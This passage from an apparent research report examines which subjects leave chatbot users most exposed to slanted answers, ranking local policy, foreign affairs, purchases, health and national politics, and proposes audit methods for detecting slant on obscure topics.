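Health falls in between. Fierce Healthcare's *US adults still turn to providers for accurate health information* describes a 2025 survey in which 85 percent of American adults got health information from healthcare providers at least sometimes, compared with 22 percent from chatbots. A doctor may correct a bad answer, but only if the patient sees the doctor afterwards. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 22 percent of adults used chatbots to learn more about a diagnosis they already had from a doctor. Another 15 percent used them to decide whether to see a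 doctor, and if an answer wrongly reassures those people that they don't need to go, they miss the person most likely to correct it. PBS reports that younger and lower-income users have turned to AI to fill gaps in their care, which suggests that the people least able to have a doctor correct an answer sometimes rely on chatbots most.

People can also check answers themselves. In the 27 countries where the Reuters Institute asked, 4 percent of all respondents said they always or often clicked through from a chatbot to the original news source, which is roughly four in ten of the 9 percent who used chatbots for news. These users were more likely than users of search engines or social media to say they clicked to verify something. But people tend to overstate such habits, and a third of those who used chatbots for news asked the chatbot itself to judge whether a source was reliable, a check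 that may be slanted if the chatbot is.

In *Learning by Chatting?* (2026), participants who searched with ChatGPT described assessing or filtering information in 43 entries, while those who used Google did so in 125. The researchers caution against treating these counts as measurements. Still, the difference is consistent with the fact that a list of links forces people to choose between sources and a single answer doesn't.

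### Which subjects come out worst?

The table ranks five kinds of subject, from most to least, by how much a single slanted answer is likely to shift a user's beliefs. "Measured" means someone has studied that factor for that kind of subject, though often under artificial conditions. "Inferred" means the judgement is an extrapolation.

| Subject | How often people ask | Slant in the answers | Movement per answer | Later correction |
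|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local or obscure policy | Rarely (inferred) | Easy to introduce where sources are few (measured on selected data voids, inferred for local policy) | Large (measured) | Rare (inferred) |
| Foreign affairs and history | Occasionally (inferred) | Favours governments that control the media, in their own languages (measured) | Small for short historical summaries, large for foreign elections (measured) | Rare (inferred) |
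| Purchases | Often (inferred) | Profitable to introduce, but of unknown size in public chatbots (inferred) | Large when a chatbot promotes a product (measured) | Partial (inferred) |
| Health | Often (measured) | Some answers are inaccurate (measured), but a consistent lean is unproven (inferred) | Laypeople often accept inaccurate answers (measured) | Fairly common (inferred from visits to professionals) |
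| Prominent national politics | Weekly for a minority (measured for news) | Varies with the chatbot and the user (measured) | Small for famous candidates, larger for policies (measured) | Common, because opposing views are easy to find (inferred) |

The top and bottom of this ranking are better supported than the middle. In the experiments by Lin and colleagues, opinions moved much more on psychedelics than on Trump and Harris. Local and obscure subjects also have fewer sources for a model to draw on and fewer people to point out a slant. Nobody has measured how often chatbots' ordinary answers about council policy are slanted, so council policy is ranked first based on how easily they could be.

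Randomised trials by AISI provide some reassurance about prominent issues. The trials had 2,858 people in the UK use either a chatbot or a search engine to research immigration, climate change, criminal justice or vaccines. Belief in true claims rose and belief in false ones fell by about the same amount with both tools, even when the researchers had instructed the chatbot to be more persuasive. But the trials tested factual claims, so a chatbot could have left people better informed while also shifting their opinions. All four issues also have plenty of good sources, so the results may not extend to issues that lack them.

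The ranking changes if we count total exposure instead of the exposure from one answer. Someone who asks about council policy once a year and about health once a week would receive the same yearly push from both if each health answer moved them only 1/52 as far. A slight but consistent lean toward one company's drugs could have more influence than a strong lean on a planning dispute. Purchases would also rank higher because people ask about them often. Kalla's eight-week experiment may have found a near-zero effect because people seldom asked about the policy in question.

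The users most exposed to hidden slant are those with no prior view who ask repeatedly, in a language with few independent sources, about something that nobody will later correct. This is an inference from separate findings about different people. Examples might include a new immigrant who depends on a chatbot to understand a school system, or a graduate managing her own investments for the first time.

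### Looking for slant where few people would notice it

Auditors have tested chatbots mostly on subjects such as abortion and climate change. Journalists and rival campaigns are also most likely to catch slanted answers on these subjects, so developers have good reason to prevent them. Timoneda found that five of the six systems kept the same position on climate change and Nazism whatever the user believed. A good result on such prominent subjects is weak evidence that a chatbot will answer without slant about a zoning rule, a minor drug or a border dispute between two small countries.

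An audit should therefore include obscure subjects, preferably drawn from questions people actually ask, and compare subjects that have many independent sources with subjects that have few. It should repeat the questions in several languages and with web search on. Demos has shown that auditors can test sub-national politics. According to Lepper, Demos researchers asked several AI services about the Scottish election on a single day and found factual errors in more than a third of the answers. Because they were checking for errors, they could have missed answers that were slanted but factually correct.

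Obscure subjects are harder to audit because they often lack an agreed account to compare an answer with. One solution is to ask specialists who disagree with each other to list the facts a fair answer would include, before they see the chatbot's answer. Auditors can then count the missing facts and check whether the omissions favour one side. This is slower than scoring a questionnaire, but it would catch a slanted answer even if every sentence in it is true.

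Scoring the text for slant doesn't show how it affects readers. To measure that, researchers would randomly assign people to read either the chatbot's usual answer or a balanced one, and report the effect separately for people with no prior view. They should let participants say they have never thought about the subject, since a 50 on a slider could mean either indifference or a considered middle position.

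People with no prior view need to make up a large part of the sample. Suppose a study has 2,000 participants and one in five has no prior view. With a standard deviation of 25 points, the estimate for those 400 people would have a margin of error of about 5 points, which is too wide to detect a mild slant. Recruiting 2,000 people with no prior view would reduce the margin to about 2 points. Adjusting for first ratings would help little because these participants have no meaningful first rating.

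Audits should also report how answers vary between users, including users who reveal nothing about themselves, and repeat the tests after each release. Developers could run Timoneda's scripts on their own systems. Auditors also need to know how often people ask about each subject, which only developers can tell them. Published figures group questions about elections with questions about recipes. A breakdown by subject and language, with enough users in each category to protect privacy, would show auditors where a small slant reaches the most people.
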